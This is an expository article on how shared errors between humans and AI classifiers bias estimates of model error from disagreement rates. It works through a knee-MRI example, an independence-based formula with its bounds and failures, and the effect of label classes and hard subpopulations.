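# Shared Errors Between Humans and AI Classifiers: Why Disagreement Rates Misstate Model Error and Team Error

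## The independence assumption and the formula built on it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. In medicine and many other fields, a person judges the same cases. For instance, a radiologist and a classifier may both decide whether each of a set of knee scans shows an injury. Both make mistakes, sometimes on the same scans. How often their mistakes coincide affects what anyone can learn about the classifier by comparing its answers with the radiologist's, and how many errors remain when the two work as a team. Research on human-AI teams often makes the simplifying assumption that the two sets of mistakes are independent. Under that assumption, the person's error rate and the rate at which the person and classifier disagree are enough to compute the classifier's error rate.

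### The basic quantities

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give counts for a case of this kind. Twelve radiologists classified 120 knee lesions from MRI scans, first on their own and then with advice from a simulated AI system. Sorting the 1,548 readings in their table by whether the radiologist's unaided answer and the AI's answer were right gives:

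| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 958 | 223 |
| Radiologist wrong | 284 | 83 |

Every quantity that the shortcut uses comes from a table like this one.

- The **true label** (Y) is the correct answer for a case, whether or not anyone knows it.
- The **human error rate** (e_H) is the share of cases the person gets wrong, here 367 of 1,548 or 23.7%. Human accuracy, α, is 1 − e_H.
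- The **model error rate** (e_M) is the share of cases the model gets wrong, here 306 or 19.8%.
- The **disagreement rate** (d) is the share of cases on which the two give different answers. With only two possible answers, they differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which happened in 507 readings or 32.8%.
- The **joint error rate** (q) is the share of cases on which both are wrong, here 83 or 5.4%.

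Human and model errors are **independent** if the joint error rate equals the product of the two error rates, q = e_H·e_M. For the knee scans, that product is 4.7%, or about 73 readings, but the human and the model were both wrong on 83. The errors coincided a little more often than independence implies, though the readings cover only 120 lesions, so the difference could be chance.

Papers usually state a related condition, **conditional independence given the label**, which means that among cases with the same true label, knowing whether the person errs doesn't help predict whether the model errs. This condition is demanding. Among the injured knees, the scans the radiologist misses would have to be no harder for the classifier than those the radiologist catches, and the same would have to hold among the healthy knees.

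### Why disagreement is attractive

A hospital that logs both answers can compute the disagreement rate d without any true labels. Measuring the model's error rate e_M directly requires the true label of every case in the sample, and for a scan that may mean waiting for an operation or for months of follow-up. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) fit one version of their method without true labels because in some domains these are expensive or do not exist.

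Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, worked out how many fallible human labels are worth one perfect label when testing a classifier. They found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates. Their calculation assumes that the tester knows the human's mislabelling rate and that the classifier and labeller are statistically independent. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for when independence fails.

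The disagreement rate needs some correction because human errors add to it too. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from user feedback have higher error rates than the best spam filters. Suppose that a filter errs on 1% of messages and its users err on 3%, independently. They will disagree on about 3.9% of messages, and the filter will be right in three quarters of those disagreements. Using the disagreement rate as the filter's error rate would overstate the filter's error almost fourfold.

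### Deriving the formula

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) state the correction as Lemma 1 of *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* Their paper is about AI systems that advise a person who makes the final decision, and the lemma covers only cases where that person's confidence exceeds a threshold. They need the disagreement rate on these cases because, in their model of trust, it determines how often the person follows the AI's advice on the rest. All probabilities below refer to the high-confidence cases, and there are two possible labels.

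1. Split the cases by whether the person is right. The disagreement rate is then α times the disagreement rate among the cases the person gets right, plus (1 − α) times the disagreement rate among the cases the person gets wrong.
2. Where the person is right, a model that disagrees with the person is wrong. The first of those two disagreement rates is therefore the model's error rate among the cases the person gets right.
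3. Where the person is wrong, the person has chosen the only wrong label there is, so a model that disagrees is right. The second disagreement rate is therefore one minus the model's error rate among the cases the person gets wrong.
4. Now assume that the model's error rate is the same in both groups, and so equal to e_M. Amin and colleagues get this from conditional independence given the label, although the step also requires that at least one of the two error rates be the same for both labels.

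The result is

d = α·e_M + (1 − α)(1 − e_M).

The first three steps hold for any person and any model with two labels. Only the fourth makes an empirical assumption, that the AI is equally likely to err whether the person is right or wrong. In the knee data, the AI was wrong in 18.9% of the readings that the radiologists got right and 22.6% of those they got wrong, and the fourth step replaces both figures with 19.8%. Without that step, d also depends on the joint error rate, as an identity in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) shows.

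For example, suppose a radiologist errs on 10% of scans and a classifier errs independently on 15%. Among 1,000 scans, the radiologist gets 900 right, and the classifier errs on 15% of those, which makes 135 disagreements. The radiologist gets 100 wrong, and the classifier is right on 85% of those, which makes 85 more. The total is 220 disagreements, so d = 0.22. Both are wrong on the remaining 15 of the radiologist's 100 errors. They agree on those scans, so comparing their answers does not reveal the errors.

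### Inverting it

Amin and colleagues use the lemma to carry a change in the model's error over to a change in disagreement. Estimating the model's error from disagreement means turning the formula round. Since α = 1 − e_H, the formula is the same as d = e_H + (1 − 2e_H)·e_M, and solving for the model error rate gives

e_M = (d − e_H) / (1 − 2e_H).

With d = 0.22 and e_H = 0.10 this is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15, the error rate that the example started from.

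The denominator, 1 − 2e_H, equals 2α − 1. It is the slope of the line that relates disagreement to model error, so if the model's error rate falls by one percentage point, the disagreement rate falls by 2α − 1 points. For the radiologist with 90% accuracy, the slope is 0.8. The person's mistakes flatten the line because correcting a model error removes a disagreement on a scan the person gets right but creates one on a scan the person gets wrong. At α = 0.5 the two effects cancel, and the disagreement rate is 50% whatever the model's error rate.

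The inversion stops being useful well before that point, because dividing by a small slope magnifies any error in d. The table below shows this for a model with a true error rate of 15% and a sample of 1,000 cases. The last column is the standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling alone.

| Human accuracy α | Slope 2α − 1 | Disagreement rate d | Standard error of the estimate of e_M |
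|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.185 | 1.4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.220 | 1.6 points |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 3.0 points |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.430 | 7.8 points |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.465 | 15.8 points |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | no estimate |

Amin and colleagues say that sensitivity is lost "for small α", which is slightly imprecise, because the loss happens when α is near one half. If we know that a person is always wrong on a two-way question, their answers are as informative as those of someone who is always right.

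The inversion also needs a value for e_H, which has to come from cases with true labels. If the radiologist's real error rate is 10% but the hospital believes it is 8%, the same 22% disagreement gives a model error rate of 16.7% instead of 15%. A hospital that has true labels for the scans its radiologist read could instead run the classifier on those scans and count the classifier's errors directly. The formula therefore saves labour mainly when the person's error rate comes from an earlier study, or when one measurement of it is used to test many models.

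For the knee scans, where e_H is 23.7% and d is 32.8%, the formula gives a model error rate of 17.2%, but the actual rate is 19.8%. A surplus of about ten joint errors in 1,548 readings is enough to produce that gap, because the formula divides by a slope of only 0.53 and so nearly doubles any discrepancy the joint errors cause in d.

### The same formula for noisy labels

Machine-learning researchers know this equation from work on data sets with wrong labels, where the person who supplied the labels is no longer of interest. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) assumes that chance flips each label independently with a fixed probability ρ below one half. The factor 1 − 2ρ plays the same role there as 2α − 1 does here, and the two slopes are identical when ρ is the human error rate, 1 − α.

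*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) extends the relation to any number of classes. If a share η of the labels is wrong and there are k classes, a classifier's error rate against the noisy labels is e_M·(1 − ηk/(k − 1)) + η. For two classes this is Lemma 1. For ten classes, with η = 0.10 and e_M = 0.15, it gives a disagreement rate of 23.3%. The formula also assumes that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. People rarely err this way. Someone who mislabels a photograph of a terrier will probably name another breed of dog. Amin and colleagues do not make this assumption, and they conclude that no comparable closed form exists for more than two classes. When the person and the model are both wrong, they may still give different answers, and how often they do depends on which wrong labels each tends to choose.

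As long as the slope is positive, the model with the lower disagreement rate also has the lower true error rate, so choosing the better of two models doesn't require knowing the human error rate. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* proves this for uniform noise, and for noise that varies from case to case if that noise is uncorrelated with the model's accuracy. This condition is another form of the independence assumption. A model that has learned to repeat the labeller's mistakes will disagree with the labeller less and look better than it is.

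### The defence and the caveat

Amin and colleagues defend conditional independence by arguing that it concerns only cases where the person is confident. They argue that such cases are easy, and that human mistakes on them are typically "sparse and noise-like" and not systematically shared with the model. For example, a radiologist might click the wrong button in a lapse of attention. The scan is no harder than others, so the classifier's chance of error on it is the same as on any other scan.

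Human errors can be sparse without being noise-like. If mistakes are rare, they can distort the disagreement rate only so much, but the model may still share them. The region contains the cases on which the person feels confident, which are not necessarily the easy ones. Amin and colleagues describe people who are confident but wrong, and consider the extreme in which confident decisions are little better than guesses. Someone who confidently misreads a scan may be responding to something in the image that looks like an injury, and a classifier given the same image may respond to it too.

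Kerrigan and colleagues also assume conditional independence, say that it is unlikely to hold exactly, and test it on two sets of images labelled by people. They use conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one labeller's answer helps predict the other's once the true label is known, and which is zero under conditional independence. It was between 0.03 and 0.04 for CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs on which people erred about 5% of the time. For ImageNet-16H, whose images are artificially distorted, it was 0.12 at the lowest distortion and 0.36 at the highest. Dependence was therefore weakest where the task was easiest, as defenders of the assumption would expect. But the measure's maximum possible value falls as mistakes become rarer, so the low figure for CIFAR-10H may partly reflect how few errors there were to share.

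The experiments in Amin and colleagues' paper cannot show whether the independence assumption holds. In their simulation of college admissions, the decision-maker is correct with a fixed probability in the high-confidence region, regardless of the applicant. In their image experiment, they generate the human answers from confusion matrices, tables of how often people gave each label to images of each true class. These answers depend on the class and not on the particular image, which builds conditional independence into the data.

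The paper's appendix describes the lemma's limits. If the person and the model share systematic failure modes, such as those involving particular subpopulations or visual artefacts, the model's error rate can differ substantially between the cases the person gets right and the cases the person gets wrong. The formula then generally fails. Relating disagreement to model error would require additional parameters to describe the dependence, which the paper does not estimate.

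### What other papers assume

Amin and colleagues support the assumption by citing *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) as an example of earlier work with similar assumptions. In that paper, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task alone, and a person who solves it alone is correct with a fixed probability *a*, "uniformly accurate across decisions". The main text does not mention independence between human and model errors, but independence follows from applying the same *a* to every case, because the person is then no more likely to be wrong on the cases that the model gets wrong. A fixed *a* is, if anything, a stronger assumption than independence. It is also doubtful where Bansal and colleagues rely on it most, because the person takes over when the model's confidence is low, and those cases may well be harder for people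 too.

Campagner and colleagues list conditional independence among the field's default assumptions. They describe it as an idealisation in which neither the person nor the algorithm sees the other's output before answering, and they acknowledge that it may not hold in many real deployments. Keeping the two apart prevents one from copying the other, but a poor scan can still mislead both.

The assumption is just as common when several classifiers judge the same cases without a person. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that their estimates converge on the true accuracies under standard independence assumptions. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) treats every pair of classifiers as independent to derive the likelihood that its method maximises. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating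 Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the looser intuition that classifiers which agree are more likely to be correct, and also use logical constraints between categories. Their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real data sets.

The assumption is safer for choosing a label than for estimating an error rate. Kerrigan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a rule assuming conditional independence can still choose the best label when the assumption is false, because that label only has to score higher than the others. But any error in q directly affects an estimate of the error rate.

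*Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) assumes independence, which it calls a simplified assumption, because agreement rates otherwise provide too few equations to solve for the error rates. When the errors of *m* classifiers may depend on one another, there are 2^m − 1 unknown error rates, including the joint ones. For one person and one model, the unknowns are e_H, e_M and q. The disagreement rate provides one equation and a separate measurement of the person provides e_H, which leaves one equation for both e_M and q. Independence supplies the missing equation, q = e_H·e_M, but disagreement counts cannot show whether it holds.

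## What disagreement reveals when errors may be shared

Without the independence assumption, the disagreement rate still has an exact relation to the two error rates, but the relation also includes the joint error rate. With two possible answers, the person and the model disagree on a case when exactly one of them is wrong. The person alone is wrong on a share e_H − q of the cases and the model alone on a share e_M − q, so

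d = e_H + e_M − 2q.

In the knee scans, the 507 disagreements equal the 367 radiologist errors plus the 306 AI errors, minus twice the 83 joint errors. This identity holds whatever caused the errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, apply it to a person and an AI. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, prove a version that averages over pairs of classifiers. They use it to find the joint error rate, q, taking the individual error rates from labelled cases and the disagreement rate from unlabelled ones. Their only unknown is q, but the hospital also lacks the AI's error rate, e_M.

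### How far off the independence formula is

The **error covariance** (c) is the joint error rate in excess of what independent errors would give, c = q − e_H·e_M. Conditional independence given the label does not by itself make c zero, as *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) shows. Replacing q in the identity with e_H·e_M + c and solving for the model error rate gives

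e_M = (d − e_H + 2c) / (1 − 2e_H).

The independence formula leaves out the 2c term, so it understates the model's error by 2c / (1 − 2e_H) when c is positive and the person is right more than half the time.

In the earlier example, the radiologist errs on 10% of scans and the classifier on 15%. If both are wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans instead of 15, the radiologist alone is wrong on 50 and the classifier alone on 100, so they disagree on 150 and d = 0.15. The independence formula then estimates the classifier's error rate as (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.0625, less than half the true rate of 0.15. The covariance between their errors is 0.05 − 0.015 = 0.035, so the formula underestimates the rate by 2 × 0.035 / 0.80 = 0.0875, or 8.75 percentage points.

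A larger sample does not remove the bias. With 1,000 scans, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.5% to 9% and exclude the true rate. With a million scans, the interval would narrow around 6.25%.

The possible size of c depends on the error rates, so it is hard to tell whether a given value is large. The **error correlation** (φ) divides c by the standard deviations of the two error indicators, √(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_M(1 − e_M)), and lies between −1 and 1. In the example, φ is about 0.33. Guo and colleagues write the joint error rate in terms of this correlation, and the same substitution shows how much a given correlation lowers the estimate. With the example's error rates, each 0.1 of φ lowers it by 2.7 points. If the radiologist erred on 25% of scans instead, each 0.1 would lower it by 6.2 points. In the knee data, a φ of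 only 0.04 accounts for the estimate's whole shortfall of 2.6 points.

The next table keeps the radiologist's error rate at 10% and the classifier's at 15% and varies only how many errors they share.

| Joint error rate q | Covariance c | Correlation φ | Disagreement rate d | Independence formula's estimate of e_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.015 | −0.14 | 0.25 | 18.75% |
| 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 15% |
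| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 6.25% |
| 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.79 | 0.05 | −6.25% |

In the top row the dependence is negative, because the radiologist and the classifier never fail on the same scan. Designers hope for this when they build a model to cover a person's weaknesses. But negative dependence produces extra disagreements, which the formula counts as model errors, so the formula overstates the model's error rate.

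Negative dependence can make the formula overstate the model's error here by at most 3.75 points, while positive dependence can make it understate that error by as much as 21.25 points. The ranges differ because, when both error rates are low, the joint error rate can fall only from the small product e_H·e_M to zero, but it can rise as far as the smaller of the two error rates. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), a paper on choosing teams of language models, gives equivalent limits for the share of cases that two models both get right.

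Evaluators of language models have a correction that can allow for dependence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a person who marks each of a model's answers as correct or incorrect, and who approves right answers at one rate and wrong answers at another. The model's accuracy is then

(share of answers approved − approval rate for wrong answers) / (approval rate for right answers − approval rate for wrong answers).

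If a case has only two possible answers and a person judges it without considering the model's answer, approving that answer is the same as agreeing with it. The radiologist in the example agrees with 800 of the classifier's 850 right answers (94.1%) and 50 of its 150 wrong ones (33.3%). The formula then gives the classifier's correct accuracy, (0.85 − 0.333) / (0.941 − 0.333) = 0.85, because the approval rate for wrong answers already includes the shared errors. But that rate applies only to one pairing of person and model. A tester who assumes that a radiologist with 90% accuracy will approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gets a classifier accuracy of 93.75%, and so an error rate of 6.25% again.

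### Using the disagreement rate without a correction

In the third row of the table, the disagreement rate equals the model's true error rate, so the uncorrected figure is right and the corrected one is badly wrong. This is because the identity can be written as d − e_M = e_H − 2q, which is zero when the model repeats exactly half of the person's errors. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* gives an example with four items and two classifiers that are each wrong on two items and both wrong on one. They disagree on half the items, and each has an error rate of one half. The disagreement rate overstates the model's error if the model repeats fewer than half of the person's errors, and understates it if the model repeats more than half.

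Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference test, and they call the resulting distortion gold standard bias. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) reviews earlier findings on the direction of this bias. The new test looks worse than it is if the two tests err independently given the patient's condition, and better than it is if their errors are highly correlated. A slight correlation can bias the result either way. Obradović complains that the literature never defined "highly correlated" precisely. For the overall error rate with two possible answers, the identity gives a definition: errors are highly correlated when the new test repeats more than half of the reference test's errors.

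### Bounds without any assumption about dependence

Suppose the hospital knows d and e_H but nothing about c. The identity gives e_M = d − e_H + 2q, so limits on q become limits on e_M:

1. The joint error rate cannot be negative, so e_M is at least d − e_H.
2. It cannot exceed the person's error rate, so e_M is at most d + e_H.
3. If d is below e_H, the person makes more errors than there are disagreements. At least e_H − d of the cases must then be joint errors, and e_M is at least e_H − d.
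4. With two possible answers, every joint error is an agreement, so q is at most 1 − d and e_M is at most 2 − d − e_H. This limit matters only when the person errs, or the two disagree, very often.

Together these give

|d − e_H| ≤ e_M ≤ the smaller of d + e_H and 2 − d − e_H.

For the radiologist and the classifier, with d = 0.15 and e_H = 0.10, the model's error rate lies between 5% and 25%. For the knee scans, it lies between 9.0% and 56.5%. A quantity is **identified** if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. The model's error rate isn't identified here, because more unlabelled scans would give a more precise estimate of d but leave the first range 20 points wide.

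The bounds give some support to Amin and colleagues' argument that rare human mistakes do little harm. The disagreement rate differs from the model's error rate by at most the person's own error rate, so if the person errs on 1% of cases, the difference is at most one percentage point. That is small if the model's error rate is 15%, but not if it is 1%. For the spam filter that errs on 1% of messages while its users err on 3%, the disagreement rate of 3.9% is compatible with any filter error rate from 0.9% to 6.9%.

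A weaker assumption than independence can narrow the range. If the hospital assumes only that c is not negative, the independence formula gives a lower limit on the model's error rate, and the range for the example is 6.25% to 25%. Obradović considers a stronger condition, a "tendency to wrongly agree", under which the new test is more likely than not to repeat an error of the reference test. He finds it plausible in certain cases where the tests share physical characteristics, such as the type of sample. If it holds for both labels, the model repeats at least half of the person's errors, so its error rate is at least d and the range is 15% to 25%.

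The direction of the disagreements can also narrow the possible range of the classifier's error rate. Suppose all 100 of the radiologist's errors are missed injuries, and the classifier reports an injury on only 60 of the scans the radiologist called healthy. The classifier caught at most 60 of the missed injuries, so it shares at least 40 of the radiologist's errors. The lower limit on its error rate rises from 5% to 13%.

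Obradović's results for the BinaxNOW rapid antigen test for COVID-19 show how informative such bounds can be. In the study for its emergency use authorisation, the antigen test missed 15.4% of the people with a positive PCR result. Obradović assumes that PCR detects 90% of infected people and never gives a false positive. The antigen test then missed 15.4% of that 90%, or 13.9% of all infected people. PCR missed another 10%. If the antigen test missed all of those too, its true miss rate was 23.9%. It cannot have caught many of them, because few people with a negative PCR result had a positive antigen result, so its true miss rate was at least 20%. Even this lower limit is above the 15.4% found by comparing the test directly with PCR.

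### Comparing the disagreement rate with the human error rate

We can test whether human and model errors are independent without true labels for the cases at hand. If they are independent, the disagreement rate is d = e_H + (1 − 2e_H)·e_M, where e_H and e_M are the human and model error rates. When e_H is below one half, the second term cannot be negative, so a disagreement rate below e_H shows that the errors are not independent.

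For example, suppose the radiologist errs on 100 of the 1,000 scans and another classifier errs on 80, with 50 scans that both get wrong. They disagree on the radiologist's other 50 errors and the classifier's other 30, so d is 0.08. With the radiologist's error rate at 0.10, the independence formula gives an impossible error rate of −2.5% for the classifier.

The check takes no extra work once e_H is known, but it misses a lot of shared error. Since d − e_H = e_M − 2q, the disagreement rate falls below e_H only when the person shares more than half of the model's errors. In the main example, the radiologist shares a third of them (50 of 150), so the example passes the check even though the formula misses more than half of the model's error. A disagreement rate above e_H is therefore weak evidence for independence.

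A value of d below e_H also needs careful interpretation. If e_H comes from an earlier study, the radiologist may have done better on the present scans. The gap may also be due to chance, since with 1,000 scans and a true disagreement rate of 10%, the standard error of d is about 0.9 percentage points.

Without a value for e_H, we can infer even less from agreement. If the human and the classifier never disagree, the identity implies only that their error rates are equal, and both could be always right or always wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts from the fact that a single disagreement proves at least one of the two is imperfect, while complete agreement neither proves nor rules out that both are perfect. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI systems, keeps two explanations of an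 agreement open as judgements come in, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias.

Corrada-Emmanuel builds an alarm for inaccurate judges that uses only the number of times each judge gave each answer, without true labels or error rates. In one example, the creators of a benchmark and GPT-4 each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or a tie. The creators called 10 ties and GPT-4 called 3. Corrada-Emmanuel checked every possible number of pairs for which each of the three choices could be correct. No combination allowed both judges to score above about 46% on all three kinds of pair, so at least one judge must be doing badly on at least one kind. The alarm does not show which judge it is.

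### What a change in disagreement means

Whether a falling disagreement rate means that a new version of a model is better than the old one depends on which errors the new version has corrected. Correcting an error that humans don't share removes a disagreement, while correcting a shared error creates one.

Let s be the share of the corrected errors that the person also makes. If the model's error rate falls by one point, the joint error rate falls by s points, and by the identity the disagreement rate falls by 1 − 2s points, so the slope of disagreement against model error is 1 − 2s. The slope 2α − 1 in Amin and colleagues' Lemma 1 is the special case s = e_H, where the person is wrong on the corrected cases as often as they are overall.

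In the main example, the classifier makes 150 errors, and the radiologist shares 50 of them. The table compares different ways of correcting 50 of the classifier's errors, starting from that example.

| Errors corrected | s | True model error | Disagreement rate | Independence formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15% | 15% | 6.25% |
| 50 unshared | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 45 unshared, 5 shared | 0.1 | 10% | 11% | 1.25% |
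| 25 unshared, 25 shared | 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 6.25% |
| 50 shared | 1 | 10% | 20% | 12.5% |

The new version is equally accurate in the last four rows, but its disagreement rate ranges from 10% to 20%. In the last row, it makes a third fewer errors than the old version, yet the formula's estimate has doubled. Someone who chose the version that disagreed less with the radiologist would keep the old one. Disagreement rates rank two models in the wrong order whenever the better model has fewer joint errors and the difference in joint errors is more than half the difference in total errors.

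In the row with s = 0.1, the estimate is still far too low, but it falls by exactly the five points that the model has improved. The formula can therefore measure improvement correctly even when it gets the error rate wrong, provided the person errs on the corrected cases at their usual rate. This assumption is weaker than full independence but just as hard to verify from disagreements alone.

Amin and colleagues also put the factor 2α − 1 in the denominator of a lower bound on how much worse a model gets at the cases where the person needs help as the model comes to agree more with the person's confident judgements. When errors are shared, α alone does not determine the slope, so the size of this bound also depends on the assumption that errors are independent.

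### More than two possible answers

With three or more possible answers, the person and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. Let w be the share of cases on which both are wrong with the same answer. Cases with exactly one error still contribute e_H + e_M − 2q to the disagreement rate, and joint errors with different answers now add q − w. The sum is

d = e_H + e_M − q − w.

When there are only two possible answers, w equals q and the earlier identity holds. When there are more, the model's error rate is d − e_H + q + w, so we need to know w as well as q. The table shows four situations where the person is wrong in 10% of cases and the disagreement rate is 15%.

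| Both wrong (q) | Both wrong with the same answer (w) | Model error rate e_M |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 5% | 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 8% | 2% | 15% |

The first three rows have the same joint error rate but different model error rates. The first and last rows have the same model error rate but different joint error rates. For this reason, *Which Models Work Well Together?* measures the two quantities separately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines them in one measure. Of the cases where at least one model errs, it takes the share where both give the same wrong answer, which is w / (e_H + e_M − q) in the notation used here. This describes how similar a pair's failures are, but the separate values of q and w can't be recovered from it.

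Some of the two-answer results still hold with more than two possible answers. The model's error rate still lies between |d − e_H| and d + e_H, but is capped at 100% instead of 2 − d − e_H. Comparing d with e_H can also still rule out independence. When e_H is below one half, independence still requires d to be at least e_H, because extra wrong answers can only add disagreements.

The formula for uniform label noise assumes that joint errors fall on the same answer only by chance, so w = q/(k − 1) for k classes. Language models choose the same wrong answer far more often than this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, so joint errors would match a third of the time by chance. Two Llama models, one apparently based on the other, matched in 97% of joint errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian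 Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models on legal questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often about an attractive-looking option.

These figures describe pairs and groups of models. A person and a model may match less often, which would lower the estimate of the model's error rate. With d at 15%, e_H at 10% and q at 5%, the model's error rate is 11.7% if a third of the joint errors match and 14.5% if nine tenths do.

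## How classes, subpopulations and artefacts make errors coincide

The independence formula misstates the model's error rate whenever the error covariance c is not zero. c can be large even if the person and the model don't influence each other or use the same cues, because some cases are harder than others for both. If a hospital's portable scanner produces blurred images, the radiologist and the classifier will both err more often on those images. Even if each errs at random on any given image, their errors will coincide more often across all the images than independence implies.

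### Splitting the covariance by group

Sort the cases into groups, such as scans from the portable scanner and scans from the fixed one. Let p_g be the share of cases in group g, h_g the person's error rate in that group and m_g the model's. The law of total covariance, a standard result in probability theory, says that

c = Σ p_g (h_g − e_H)(m_g − e_M) + Σ p_g c_g.

The sum before the plus sign is the between-group covariance. It is positive when the groups that are harder for the person also tend to be harder for the model. The sum after the plus sign is the within-group covariance, which is the average of the error covariances c_g inside the groups.

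With only two groups, the between-group covariance is the product of p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in one group, the difference between the person's two error rates, and the difference between the model's two error rates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scans come from the portable scanner. The radiologist errs on 30% of those and 5% of the rest, and the classifier errs on 35% of those and 10% of the rest. Their overall error rates are 10% and 15%, the same as in the earlier example. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 21 of the portable scans and 4 of the others. That makes 25 joint errors, compared with 15 if their errors were independent overall. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.01, and the independence formula gives a classifier error rate of 12.5% instead of 15%.

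Both error rates must vary between the groups for the between-group covariance to be nonzero, because the two differences are multiplied. If the classifier handled blurred scans as well as sharp ones, this covariance would be zero however badly the radiologist did on the blurred scans.

### When the groups are the true labels

Conditional independence given the label makes the within-group covariance zero when the groups are the true labels. It does nothing to the between-group covariance, which is

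c = π(1 − π)(h₁ − h₀)(m₁ − m₀),

where π is the share of cases that are positive, h₁ and m₁ are the error rates on positive cases, and h₀ and m₀ are the error rates on negative ones. This is zero only if all the cases have the same label, or if the person or the model errs equally often on both labels.

Lemma 1 of Amin and colleagues therefore needs a condition that the paper does not state, as a short calculation confirms. Suppose that 10% of knees are injured. The radiologist and the classifier each catch 70% of the injuries (a sensitivity of 0.70) and correctly clear 98% of the healthy knees (a specificity of 0.98). Their errors are independent given the label. For 10,000 scans:

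| | Injured (1,000) | Healthy (9,000) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist wrong | 300 | 180 | 480 |
| Classifier wrong | 300 | 180 | 480 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 3.6 | 93.6 |
| Disagreements | 420 | 352.8 | 772.8 |

The human and the classifier each have an error rate of 4.8%, and they disagree on 7.73% of scans. The formula estimates the classifier's error rate as (0.0773 − 0.048) / (1 − 0.096) = 0.032, which is about a third too low, even though the lemma's stated assumption holds exactly.

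The assumption applies to injured and healthy knees separately, but the proof wrongly concludes from it that the classifier's overall error rate is the same on the scans the radiologist gets right as on all scans. The proof's wording for this step is that the assumption is "applied and then marginalized over Y", which means averaged over the labels. However, the two averages use different mixes of labels. Injured knees make up 10% of all scans, 7.4% of the scans the radiologist gets right and 62.5% of those the radiologist gets wrong. The classifier's error rate is 4.1% on the scans the radiologist gets right and 19.5% on the others, while the proof uses 4.8% for both.

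Adding the missing condition closes the gap, but that condition is hard to meet. In screening, where most cases are healthy, the share of diseased cases that readers miss is usually larger than the share of healthy cases they falsely flag. A classifier trained mainly on healthy cases is likely to do the same.

The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the hospital sets the classifier to flag anything suspicious, so that it misses only 5% of injuries but raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy knees. The radiologist still does worse on injured knees, but the classifier now does worse on healthy ones, so the covariance is slightly negative. The formula then gives 9.8%, when the classifier's true error rate is 9.5%.

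Amin and colleagues' experiments do not reveal the gap. Their simulated admissions officer has a fixed accuracy, which satisfies the missing condition. Their image experiment uses five kinds of everyday object and five breeds of dog, and people are less accurate on the dogs. If the model is also less accurate on them, the errors will coincide more often than they would by chance across the whole set, even though, given the label, the simulated human answers are independent of the model's. The covariance split applies to this experiment, but the two-answer formula does not, because there are ten classes.

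### Hard subpopulations

A **subpopulation** is an identifiable group of cases, such as patients with a given skin tone or images from one scanner. Even a small one can make the formula very inaccurate. Suppose that 90% of cases are ordinary, and that the person and the model each err on 5% of them. On the other 10%, the person errs half the time and the model 60% of the time. Assume also that their errors are independent within each group.

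The person's overall error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 10.5%. They disagree on 9.5% of the ordinary cases and 50% of the hard ones, so the overall disagreement rate is d = 0.1355. The formula gives (0.1355 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.05, which is the model's error rate on the ordinary cases alone.

This follows from a general result:

1. Inside each group, errors are independent, so the disagreement rate there is h_g + (1 − 2h_g)·m_g.
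2. Averaging over the groups gives d = e_H + Σ p_g(1 − 2h_g)·m_g.
3. The formula subtracts e_H and divides by 1 − 2e_H, and 1 − 2e_H is itself the average Σ p_g(1 − 2h_g).

The estimate is therefore

Σ p_g(1 − 2h_g)·m_g / Σ p_g(1 − 2h_g).

This is a mean of the model's error rates in the groups, but it weights each group by its size times 1 − 2h_g instead of by its size alone. Groups where the person makes fewer errors therefore count for too much relative to the others. A group where the person is guessing has a weight of zero, so the model's error rate there has no effect on the estimate.

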